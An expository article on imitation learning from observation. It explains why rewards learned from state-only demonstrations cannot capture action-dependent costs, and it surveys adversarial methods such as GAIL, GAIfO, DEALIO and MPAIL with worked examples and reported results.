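# State-only and state-transition rewards when demonstrations lack recorded actions

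## Demonstrations that show states but not actions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator that already has it. Most methods require recordings of both the states the demonstrator passed through and the actions it took in them. In imitation from observation, the actions are missing, so the system has to work out what the task is and how to do it from only a sequence of body poses or video frames.

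In Motion #84 of the KIT Whole-Body Human Motion Database, a typical example, a person walks along a lopsided figure of eight. According to the database's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its motion files give the body's location and rotation and the joint angles of a standard human model a hundred times a second. An animator could redraw the walk from these numbers, but they do not include the force in the walker's calf or the nerve signals that produced it. A robot needs something of that sort to walk the same figure, because it moves by sending commands to motors.

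Gait laboratories do record some forces. At AIST, a Japanese research institute, people walked barefoot down a straight 10-metre path wearing 55 to 59 reflective markers, which cameras tracked at 200 Hz, while force plates measured the push of the ground at 1000 Hz. A mechanical model of the body can turn such data into the net turning force at each joint. This does not show how the muscles around the joint share the work, because many different divisions give the same movement. Sylvester, Lautzenheiser and Kramer (2021), in *Muscle forces and the demands of human walking*, explain that researchers rarely measure muscle forces directly because the sensors generally require surgery and a single study normally covers one joint or one muscle. They instead estimated the forces for ten walkers and got an average peak of 3,025 newtons in the muscle group that pushes the foot off the ground. Models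 of this kind estimate forces by assuming that the body minimizes some criterion, often the sum of muscle activations raised to a power.

Actions can be missing from a demonstration because measuring them is impractical, or simply because nobody recorded them. When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, the robot can log both its joint angles and the torques at its joints. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) uses this example for the conventional case, in which actions are recorded. A phone camera filming the same arm records only images.

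Demonstrations may also lack usable actions because the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies, a problem that better sensors would not solve. Even a perfect record of calf-muscle forces corresponds to no command that a robot with electric motors can issue. The same problem can arise between bodies that look alike. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that a robot with a low speed limit cannot copy a faster robot's actions one by one. In these cases, filling in the demonstrator's actions would not help, because the learner can use only its own.

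### States, actions and rewards

The Markov decision process is the standard description of such problems. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment. Strictly, it must contain everything the next moment depends on, so a walker's state includes the speeds of its joints as well as their angles. An *action* a is the control applied in that state, and the *dynamics* T(s'|s,a) give the probability that the next state is s'. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

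A *reward* r is a number attached to each step, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The learner tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a good policy by trial and error, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behavior.

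A policy fits one body in one setting, but if the setting changes, one can train a new policy on the same reward. This is the main use that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) had in mind in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward is also a hypothesis about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, which may be useful even if no robot ever acts on it.

Rewards differ in what they take as input:

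- A *state-only reward* r(s) depends on one state. For the walker it might be high whenever the head is at standing height.
- A *state-transition reward* r(s,s') depends on a state and its successor, for instance on the distance covered between two frames.
- A *state-action reward* r(s,a) depends on a state and the action taken in it. It can charge for effort, which the other two can do only so far as effort shows in the movement.

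One can compute the first two directly from Motion #84. For the state-action reward the file lacks an input.

### Occupancy measures

Much of the theory of imitation is about how often things happen under a policy, and the *occupancy measure* is the exact version of that. There is one for each form of reward:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s)

ρ_π(s,s') = ρ_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a)

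The first formula adds up the probability that the policy is in state s at each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, with later steps discounted. The factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to one, so it is a probability distribution. Some papers omit this factor, but that changes nothing below because it cancels in every ratio. The second formula splits each state's share among the actions the policy takes there, and the third splits it among the next states.

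These measures are useful because a policy's expected discounted reward depends on nothing else. For a state-action reward it equals

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a),

with the sum over all state-action pairs, and the same holds for the other two forms with their own measures. It follows that if two policies have the same measure over states, every state-only reward gives them the same total, however differently they behave otherwise.

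Dividing the state-action measure by the state measure gives the policy, π(a|s) = ρ_π(s,a) / ρ_π(s), in every state the policy reaches. A learner that reproduces the demonstrator's state-action measure has therefore copied the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator reaches. The third formula does not guarantee this, because it sums over the actions and so loses each action's separate contribution.

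### Imitation when the actions are on record

When demonstrations include actions, the simplest method is *behavioral cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy π to predict the demonstrator's action a from the state s. Training minimizes the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs and requires no trial and error. The method's weakness is that errors compound. A cloned walker that leans slightly too far forward enters a state that appears nowhere in the recordings. It hasn't been trained on how to act there, so its next error is likely to be larger, and it drifts further from anything the demonstrator did. More demonstrations help, but they can be costly to collect.

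Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced an approach that most methods for action-free demonstrations later adapted. They asked what policy results from inferring a reward through inverse reinforcement learning and then optimizing it. They concluded that this procedure looks for a policy whose state-action occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, where the penalty on complicated rewards determines how closeness is measured. If so, an algorithm can match the occupancy measures directly and skip the computationally demanding inner loop of older algorithms, which solved a whole reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

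The method, usually shortened to GAIL, borrows its machinery from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The detecting network is the *discriminator* D. It takes a state-action pair and returns a number between 0 and 1. Here and in everything that follows, a high D means "demonstrator" and a low D means "learner". Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention, and costs in place of rewards, so their formulas appear here with D and 1 − D exchanged and the sign reversed. Training repeats four steps:

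1. The learner acts in its environment with its current policy, and the program stores the state-action pairs that result.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and the demonstrator's, so as to raise the average of log D(s,a) over the demonstrator's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D(s,a)) over the learner's.
3. The program computes a reward for each of the learner's pairs from the discriminator's output.
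4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy a little in the direction of higher reward.

A short calculation shows why the output of a classifier can serve as a reward. Write ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure (E for "expert", the usual word in this literature) and ρ_π for the learner's. For any single pair, the discriminator's objective is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so the ideal discriminator is

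D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)),

and from this

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log (ρ_E(s,a) / ρ_π(s,a)).

The right-hand side is the *log density ratio*. Suppose some combination of pose and torque makes up 3% of the demonstrator's measure and 1% of the learner's. The ideal discriminator output is then 0.75 and the log ratio is log 3, about 1.1, so the learner gains by doing this more often. If the learner overshoots until the shares are reversed, the output falls to 0.25 and the reward to −1.1. Averaged over the learner's own pairs, the log ratio equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's measure from the demonstrator's, which is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. Policy steps that raise this reward therefore bring the measures closer together. The ratio changes whenever the policy does, so the program has to keep re-estimating it. Burnwal and colleagues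 note that in practice training alternates between the two networks without ever bringing the discriminator to its optimum.

Fu and colleagues use the log ratio as their reward, and this form is also relevant to the later methods. Ho and Ermon's reward is similar: −log(1 − D), which for the ideal discriminator equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π). It corresponds to a different measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of how to turn the ratio into a reward as a separate design step, made after the ratio is estimated.

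That step can change what an experiment measures. Ho and Ermon's reward, −log(1 − D), rises with the ratio, as the log ratio does, but is always positive. In the example above, it would be about 1.4 before the overshoot and 0.3 after it. In a task that ends when the walker falls over, a reward that is never negative encourages the learner to stay upright, whether or not its gait resembles the demonstrations. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that in tasks of variable length, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives as long as the set-up did not correct for early endings, which suggests that much of the apparent imitation came from the bonus for survival.

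In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. Behavioral cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL also needed many simulator steps, about as many as it had taken to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

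The adversarial approach is still criticized mainly for its instability. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues tried to reduce this instability by changing how the density ratio is turned into a reward, while keeping the discriminator and the ratio itself the same. They had a language model propose new reward functions and scored each one by how closely a policy trained with it matched the demonstrations. The best-scoring function outperformed the hand-designed ones, including GAIL's, on control tasks and small video games not used in the search.

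GAIL is a limited source of rewards, though. If training succeeds completely, the two measures are equal, the ideal discriminator returns 0.5 for every pair, and the log ratio is zero everywhere. This leaves a good policy but a flat reward, so Fu and colleagues count GAIL as a method for copying behavior and not as inverse reinforcement learning proper. A reward that still works under new dynamics requires more structure in the discriminator.

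For Motion #84, the problem arises earlier, at the second step of the loop. The learner's half of the training data is easy to get, since a robot can log its own commands. The demonstrator's half requires state-action pairs (s,a), but the file contains no actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning in general. Without actions, one cannot compute the demonstrator's average cost and compare it with that of other policies. One remedy is to estimate the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and returns the action that probably led from the first to the second. The paper instead changes the goal, requiring only that the learner's actions have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator's. A discriminator needs only states to judge this.

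## Which rewards can be learned when actions are missing

Inverse reinforcement learning tests a candidate reward by comparing averages. It looks for a reward r that makes the following difference as large as possible, usually with a penalty on complicated candidates:

(demonstrator's average of r) − (highest average of r that any policy reaches)

The difference is at most zero because the second term includes the demonstrator's own policy. It equals zero when no policy does better than the demonstrator, which makes r a possible explanation of the demonstrator's behavior.

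One can estimate the average reward of other policies by running them, but the demonstrator's average has to come from the recording. For a state-only reward, one scores every frame and averages the scores, discounting later frames. For a state-transition reward, one does the same with each pair of successive frames. For a state-action reward, the average is Σ ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a), and a recording without actions does not give ρ_E(s,a).

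*MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) notes in a footnote that, without additional assumptions, a learner that sees only states cannot learn to optimize a cost that depends on actions. If two action sequences produce the same sequence of states, the recording gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Their own guarantee covers costs on single states, and they note that it extends to costs on state pairs. To put the argument in terms of rewards, suppose the true reward r* depends only on state pairs. The learner's shortfall is the demonstrator's average of r* minus the learner's. This shortfall cannot exceed the largest such gap over a class of candidate rewards that includes r*. If training shrinks the largest gap to zero, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator on r*, even though r* is still unknown. When r* depends on actions, it lies outside the class and the bound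 no longer applies. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, also assume that the cost depends only on what the learner can observe.

### Four positions on a ring

A small example shows what each form of reward can express. An agent starts at one of four positions on a ring, chosen uniformly at random. It can take a gentle clockwise step, a forceful clockwise step or a gentle counterclockwise step. A clockwise step earns 1, minus 0.5 if it is forceful, and a counterclockwise step earns 0. The demonstrator always goes clockwise and steps gently 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 per step on average.

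| Policy | True reward per step | Share of each position | Share of each clockwise pair | Share of each counterclockwise pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle, clockwise | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Demonstrator | 0.95 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always forceful, clockwise | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always counterclockwise | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

All four policies spend a quarter of their time in each position, since going around a ring in either direction visits every position equally often. Every state-only reward therefore gives them the same total. A learner that matched the demonstrator's state frequencies perfectly might still walk backwards and earn no reward. Torabi and colleagues warn that two earlier methods, which imitate the demonstrator's state distribution, may fail on cyclic tasks for this reason.

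We can infer the demonstrator's direction from state pairs, but not the force it applies. A counterclockwise learner produces pairs that the demonstrator never does, so the pairs distinguish the two directions. But the first three rows of the table have identical pair frequencies, even though their policies receive rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.5 per step.

Someone who knew the true reward would naturally convert it to a reward on pairs by averaging it over the actions the demonstrator used. This gives 0.95 to each clockwise pair and 0 to each counterclockwise pair, which matches the demonstrator's average exactly. But the always-gentle and always-forceful policies both earn 0.95 a step under this reward, so training on it does not favor either one. Changing these values would not help, because both policies produce the same pairs and therefore earn the same reward.

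The learner's behavior then depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Torabi and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning usually adds a constraint that selects the most random policy that fits. On the ring, the most random policy with the demonstrator's state pairs uses the two clockwise steps equally often. It earns 0.75 per step, less than the demonstrator does.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Torabi and colleagues accept that several policies can share one set of pair frequencies, because they ask only for the same effect on the world, and the forceful learner achieves that. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, hold that the reward in many tasks, including locomotion and robotic manipulation, depends on the action as well as the state. If force wears out the motors or drains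 the battery, the forceful learner has missed part of the reward.

### Identifying, inferring and adding

The claim that one cannot learn a state-action reward from states alone is about what the data can identify. It does not limit what a reward can take as input once someone has inferred the actions, or what a designer can add to the reward by hand.

Demonstrations do not fully determine the reward even when every action is recorded. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrator. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from the known result that this ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior. The ambiguity can be described exactly if one assumes that the demonstrator chooses noisily, with better actions exponentially more likely and no action ruled out. Two rewards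 r(s,a) then lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, an adjustment built from a function of states (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*).

On the ring, the gentle and the forceful clockwise step lead to the same position, so shaping changes their rewards by the same amount. The difference between the two rewards is therefore the same in every reward that fits the recorded actions. If the demonstrator takes gentle steps nine times as often as forceful ones, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2, in units of the noise in its choices. (The ring's demonstrator fits the model only roughly, since the model predicts a counterclockwise step about once in 91 steps.) Without recorded actions, the difference could be anything.

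*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. Two rewards that yield the same data are indistinguishable, but this ambiguity is harmless if they also yield the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policies. The paper also proves that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous. Deleting the actions from a recording is such a computation, so the shortened recording can never identify more about the reward than the full one.

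The ring fails their test. Suppose one reward subtracts 0.5 for using force and another has no such penalty. An optimal demonstrator goes clockwise under both, so the state pairs are the same. But the optimal policies differ, because a forceful step is a mistake only under the first reward.

Inferring the actions seems to offer a way out. If a model fills in the action between each pair of frames, one can fit a reward r(s,a) to the completed recording. The difficulty is in the formula for the probability that action a led from s to s':

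P(a|s,s') = T(s'|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b T(s'|s,b) π(b|s)

Yang and colleagues point out that the answer depends on whose behavior the policy π on the right-hand side describes. For a clockwise pair on the ring, T equals 1 for both clockwise actions and drops out, leaving only how often the policy uses each one. That ratio is nine to one for the demonstrator, but one to one for a learner that practices by choosing its steps at random. A model trained on the learner's practice would therefore assign equal probability to gentle and forceful actions for each of the demonstrator's steps. A reward fitted to these guesses would imply that the demonstrator did not mind using force. The reward would accept actions as input, but the way it scored force would come from the learner's practice.

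Estimates of muscle force in walkers have a similar problem, because they already assume that the body minimizes something such as muscle activation. A reward fitted to those forces might well penalize effort, but that penalty would already have been built into the model used to estimate them.

A designer can always add an action term to the reward by hand, because the learner knows its own actions. On the ring, subtracting 0.1 for every forceful step makes the gentle policy the only best one. The learner then earns a true reward of 1 a step and outperforms the demonstrator. Penalties on a robot's motor torques work in the same way. However, these penalties express the designer's judgment, which the demonstrations cannot confirm. If the demonstrator were walking for exercise and wanted forceful steps, the recording could contain the same state pairs, and the penalty would be a mistake. Where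 force also has a benefit, such as speed, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty as well as its sign. Sun and colleagues discuss hand-designed costs that measure distance from the demonstration, and warn that a policy trained on them is only as good as those costs, which can be far from the true ones. The warning applies equally to a torque penalty.

### When a state pair fixes the action

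Without the forceful step, the ring has only one action for each pair of neighboring positions. Write a(s,s') for that action. The reward

r̃(s,s') = r(s, a(s,s'))

then agrees with the true reward at every step of every policy, and a reward on state pairs loses nothing.

The general condition is that the dynamics are injective in the action, meaning that no two actions from the same state can lead to the same next state. Yang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, matching the demonstrator's state pairs is the same objective as matching its state-action pairs. This is a special case of a theorem about the gap between the two objectives. Kidambi and colleagues stress that deterministic dynamics are not enough. The full ring is deterministic, but two actions produce each clockwise state pair.

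Whether the condition holds also depends on what the state includes. If the recording included the arrival speed at each position, and forceful steps led to faster arrivals, the pair would show the demonstrator's action.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that many robots come close to meeting the condition. They consider a robot whose actions are the forces or torques u at its joints. With q for the joint positions, q̇ for their speeds and q̈ for their accelerations, its motion obeys

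M(q) q̈ + C(q,q̇) q̇ + G(q) = u.

M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its own motion, and G gravity. To recover the action from two successive states:

1. Read the positions and speeds from both states.
2. Divide the change in speed by the time between the states, which gives the approximate acceleration.
3. Put positions, speeds and acceleration into the left-hand side. The result is u.

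This gives only one value of u, up to an error from the second step that is small if the time between states is short. By the definition above, this requirement is the same as injective dynamics, although Cheng and colleagues present it as weaker.

Experiments on six simulated control tasks tested the conclusion by comparing GAIL with a version whose discriminator receives only state pairs. Each method had five training runs per task. On a simulated humanoid, the average score was 4,765 with actions and 4,897 without, compared with 5,600 for the demonstrator. On a one-legged hopper, the average was 3,230 with actions and 3,252 without. The version without actions scored slightly higher on five of the six tasks, but the differences were within the noise.

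These results show that actions can be redundant for a machine with one motor per joint and a fully recorded state, but they do not carry over to every robot. For example, the equation has no term for contact with the ground. A robot standing on two feet can press them apart against the friction of the floor, gently or hard, so its torques can vary while its positions and speeds stay the same.

The condition fails badly in other bodies. Yang and colleagues give the example of robotic hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. A recording of the hand's poses cannot show whether the demonstrator preferred a light grip or a tight one, so a reward learned from it cannot include that preference.

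Human muscles raise the same problem, because they can only pull. Muscles on opposite sides of a joint work against each other, and people often tense both at once to stiffen the joint, which physiologists call co-contraction. If one side turns the joint with 50 newton-metres and the other resists with 30, the limb moves exactly as it would if the first side applied 20 with no resistance, but the muscles use more energy. Energy use can therefore be only partly inferred from motion capture. A jump clearly uses more energy than a step, but the extra energy used to stiffen a knee may not affect the joint angles at all.

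### Converting one form of reward into the other

A state-transition reward always has an equivalent state-action reward if one knows the dynamics. One averages over the states that the action might lead to:

r̄(s,a) = Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) r(s,s')

Every policy gets the same expected total from r̄ as from r. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this equivalence for rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state together. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) have robots learn a cost on state pairs and plan with it. They use the conversion to derive the policy that such a cost implies, and also discuss the limits on what state pairs alone can identify.

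Recovering r(s,s') from a known r̄(s,a) means solving the same equation for r(s,s'). Each state has one equation per available action and one unknown per possible next state. On the ring, every position has three equations and two unknowns. The gentle step requires the clockwise pair to have a reward of 1, but the forceful step requires 0.5, so there is no solution.

Randomness can make the conversion possible. Suppose the ring is slippery, so that a gentle clockwise step leaves the walker in place one time in five, while a forceful step always succeeds. A gentle step is now worth 0.8 on average and a forceful one is still worth 0.5. Staying put is a new outcome, so its reward is a third unknown. The solution gives 0.5 to a clockwise pair, 2 to staying put and 0 to a counterclockwise pair. A gentle step then earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 on average and a forceful step earns 0.5, which match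 the original values.

On the slippery ring, an observer who knows the failure rate can also work out how often the demonstrator steps gently. If it steps gently 90% of the time and a fifth of those steps fail, it stays put in 18% of all steps. Dividing 18% by 20% recovers the 90%, even though no single pair of frames shows which clockwise action the demonstrator took. In general, both calculations work when no action's probabilities over next states are a weighted sum of the other actions' probabilities. This condition is weaker than requiring each pair of frames to determine the action, but the calculations need accurate frequencies and exact knowledge of the dynamics.

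Oddly, the resulting reward is highest for failing to move. Failure earns 2 only because it is evidence of a gentle step. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. The expected rewards stay the same only under the dynamics used in the calculation. If the ring dries out and gentle steps always succeed, the learner never collects the 2 for staying put, and gentle and forceful steps both earn 0.5. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that knowing a reward up to S'-redistribution is not enough for it to carry over to new environments.

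## Adversarial imitation from pairs of successive states

Motion #84 contains many successive poses but no actions. GAIL's training loop can still run on it if the discriminator classifies pairs of successive states. Torabi and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO). Many later methods keep its basic loop and change one part.

### Deriving GAIfO

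The derivation starts with two stages, inverse reinforcement learning and then ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The first stage looks for the cost

c̃ = argmax_c { min_π E_π[c(s,s')] − E_E[c(s,s')] − ψ(c) }.

Here E_π is the average over the pairs that a policy π produces, E_E is the average over the demonstrator's pairs, and ψ is a penalty on complicated cost functions. Setting r = −c gives the earlier comparison of average rewards, restricted to rewards on state pairs. The second stage trains a policy to minimize c̃.

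Intuitively, useful transitions are rare. Only a small fraction of all possible pairs of poses occurs in walking, for example, and the penalty for a pair should grow with its distance from the pairs that do.

As with GAIL, one can skip the separate search over policies for each candidate cost. The paper's main proposition shows that the two-stage procedure produces the same state-transition occupancy measure as solving

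min_π ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E), where ψ*(x) = max_c { Σ x(s,s') c(s,s') − ψ(c) }.

The function ψ* is the *convex conjugate* of ψ. It measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are, in a way that depends on the choice of ψ. The proof has three steps:

1. Since a policy's average cost depends only on its occupancy measure, one can search over achievable measures instead of policies.
2. By the minimax principle, one can swap the maximum over costs and the minimum over measures. The maximum is then on the inside, and by definition it equals ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).
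3. Every achievable measure belongs to at least one policy, so the best measure can be turned back into a policy.

To see what ψ* does, suppose ψ is zero for costs between −1 and 1 and infinite for all others. The maximizing cost is then 1 for pairs that the learner produces more often than the demonstrator and −1 for pairs it produces less often, so ψ* is the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. If a learner on the ring goes clockwise half the time, its frequency is off by 1/8 for each of the eight pairs, so ψ* is 1, compared with 0 for a learner that always goes clockwise.

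The proposition guarantees a measure but not a particular policy, since several policies can share one measure. At each position on the ring, a policy's three action probabilities sum to one, so two are free. The state pairs fix only one number, the probability of going clockwise.

(The proof also leaves out a bonus for random behavior that GAIL's objective includes. Torabi and colleagues did this to simplify the analysis, noting that Ho and Ermon had set the bonus to zero in more than 80% of their successful experiments.)

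To get a practical algorithm, they chose a penalty whose conjugate is a discriminator's training objective. It is infinite unless every pair has a negative cost, which means a positive reward. Otherwise it equals the demonstrator's average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)), which is smallest at r = log 2. The conjugate is

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_D { E_E[log D(s,s')] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,s'))] }.

This is GAIL's objective with s' in place of a. The original paper trains its discriminator to output values near 0 for the demonstrator and near 1 for the learner, so D and 1 − D are swapped here.

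### The training loop

GAIfO initializes a policy network and a discriminator network with random weights, then repeats GAIL's four steps on state pairs until the policy stops improving. It stores the pairs (s,s') from the learner's latest runs, trains the discriminator on these pairs and the demonstrator's, and gives each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s,s')). It then updates the policy to increase this reward, using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

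Only the discriminator works without actions; the policy update still needs the learner's own actions, because it makes them more or less likely.

On the ring, number the positions 1 to 4 clockwise and take the learner that goes clockwise half the time. The pair (1,2) has a share of 1/4 in the demonstrator's data and 1/8 in the learner's, so the ideal discriminator output is

D*(1,2) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3,

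and the reward is −log(1/3), or about 1.10. The demonstrator never produces the reverse pair (2,1), so D*(2,1) = 0 and the reward is −log 1 = 0. A clockwise step therefore earns 1.10 and a counterclockwise step nothing, and the policy update makes clockwise steps more frequent.

Once the learner goes clockwise three quarters of the time, D*(1,2) falls to 4/7 and the reward to 0.85. When it always goes clockwise, they fall to 1/2 and log 2, or about 0.69. The reward for each clockwise step shrinks as the learner gets better at the task, which is one reason not to treat the final discriminator as a finished reward.

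### Pendulums, a hopper and a walker

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on four simulated tasks in which the state was a short list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The tasks were balancing a double pendulum, swinging a single pendulum up from below, and controlling the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. They also tested a version that learns from images. The demonstrators were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward. They varied the number of demonstrations and averaged scores over ten trials, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

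Two of the baselines also learned without actions. Behavioral cloning from observation (BCO) infers the missing actions and then clones them. Time-contrastive networks (TCN) reward the learner for being close to where the demonstrator was at the same time step. The third baseline, GAIL, had the demonstrator's actions.

GAIfO beat the other two action-free methods by a large margin in most of the experiments, and it performed about as well as GAIL. The paper offers an explanation for each failure:

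- On the double pendulum, TCN did badly, perhaps because the task only requires keeping the pendulum upright, and matching the demonstrator's timing is an unnecessary restriction. BCO did very well, which suggests that it inferred the actions accurately and that its errors did not build up.
- On the swing-up task, BCO failed. Success depends on several specific actions in a row, and one deviation lets the pendulum drop. TCN also failed, possibly because its learned encoding represented the goal poorly. GAIfO and GAIL matched the demonstrator.
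- On Hopper and Walker2D, TCN had trouble with cyclic motion, since the same pose recurs at many time steps. BCO seemed to drift off course early, before the robot had learned to stand, and so it never got as far as hopping or walking. GAIfO practices with its own policy and can correct such deviations during training.

These are plausible hypotheses, but the experiments did not test them separately. GAIfO's parity with GAIL is also partly to be expected, because when a simulated robot's joint positions and speeds are fully recorded, most of the action can usually be inferred from a pair of successive states. In the double pendulum, Hopper and Walker2D tasks, an episode normally ends when the pendulum or robot falls. GAIfO's reward is always positive, so some of its score on these tasks may come from the survival bonus that also affects GAIL.

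### Learning with less practice

TRPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, so each update needs fresh data from the current policy and cannot reuse earlier data. Burnwal and colleagues list this among GAIfO's primary limitations. In *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Torabi, Geiger and colleagues (2019) explain that an experiment takes thousands of iterations, each of which runs the policy several times. This is quick in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

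Their early remedy replaced the policy network with a *linear-quadratic regulator*. If the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic, one can calculate the best controller directly. It has the form aₜ = Kₜsₜ + kₜ, with separate values of K and k for each time step. At each iteration, the program fits a linear model f to the robot's recent movements. The regulator needs a cost on states and actions, so the program scores the pair (s, f(s,a)), using the predicted next state in place of the real one. As in the earlier conversion, this turns a state-transition reward into a state-action reward using estimated dynamics. The program then passes a quadratic approximation of the result to the regulator.

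The test was a reaching task on a six-jointed robot arm. In simulation, with five runs of the controller per iteration, the method quickly overtook GAIfO and peaked around iteration 30. On the physical arm, it began to outperform the simulated version within 25 iterations. But performance in simulation declined from around iteration 60. According to the paper, GAIfO should eventually perform better in any case, because a neural network can represent more complex policies than a linear controller.

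*DEALIO* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2021) kept the linear dynamics model but changed the controller update and the discriminator. The new update runs the regulator's calculation, then applies a model-free correction for the part of the cost that the quadratic approximation misses. The discriminator is a quadratic function of the two states whose coefficients come from a neural network. This design worked much better than approximating an ordinary network after training, perhaps because an ordinary network's surface is too complicated for a local approximation to be very informative.

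On four simulated tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole and opening a door, DEALIO learned from 20 demonstrations with far less interaction with the simulator than GAIfO and reached a higher final score. These results are averages over ten training runs per task. DEALIO's main limitation is that each controller works only for one starting state and goal.

MPAIL, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the policy network and plans instead. At each time step, it does the following:

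1. Sample many short sequences of actions.
2. Use a model of the robot to predict the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. Score each sequence by adding up log D − log(1 − D) over its predicted state pairs, plus a learned estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan.
4. Combine the sequences into one plan, with the most weight on those that score best, and carry out its first action.

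MPAIL trains its discriminator as GAIfO does. In a simulated driving task, it needed less than half as much practice as a baseline labeled GAIL, which also used state pairs and was therefore in effect a version of GAIfO. Some of this advantage came from the approximate model of the car that MPAIL was given at the start. It showed no such advantage in balancing a pole on a cart, where it had to learn its model.

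Planning helped more clearly on a real miniature car. Each method learned in simulation from one recorded drive, which contained only positions and speeds, and then drove the real car without further training. Over the best five laps, MPAIL was off the demonstrated track by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.56 m for the GAIL baseline. A third method planned with the baseline's learned reward, which reduced the error to 0.37 m. So the baseline's reward was better than its policy, but the best result required planning during training as well. MPAIL averaged 0.7 m/s, compared with 1.0 m/s for the demonstrator.

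*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) applies adversarial imitation to safety. It uses a predictive model and learns a *barrier function*, which marks the states a controller should stay within.

*Off-policy* methods reduce the practice needed more directly, by storing all of the learner's experience in a replay buffer and training on it repeatedly. The discriminator then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of the learner's past policies, so the theory above no longer applies exactly. In the ring example, suppose half of the buffer comes from the learner that went clockwise half the time and half from a later one that always goes clockwise. The mixture goes clockwise 75% of the time, so a clockwise step still receives a reward of 0.85 and a counterclockwise step receives 0. The reward therefore still favors clockwise steps,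 even though the current policy already matches the demonstrator.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPAIL2, which combines a replay buffer with planning. MPAIL2 compresses observations into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, learns to predict how this state changes, and scores pairs of latent states. In under 40 minutes, a real robot arm learned to pick up and place an object from demonstrations that contained no actions or rewards, and it succeeded in 82% of test trials. Behavioral cloning with the demonstrator's actions succeeded in 12%. A reinforcement learning method given both actions and rewards succeeded in 0% after the same amount of practice.

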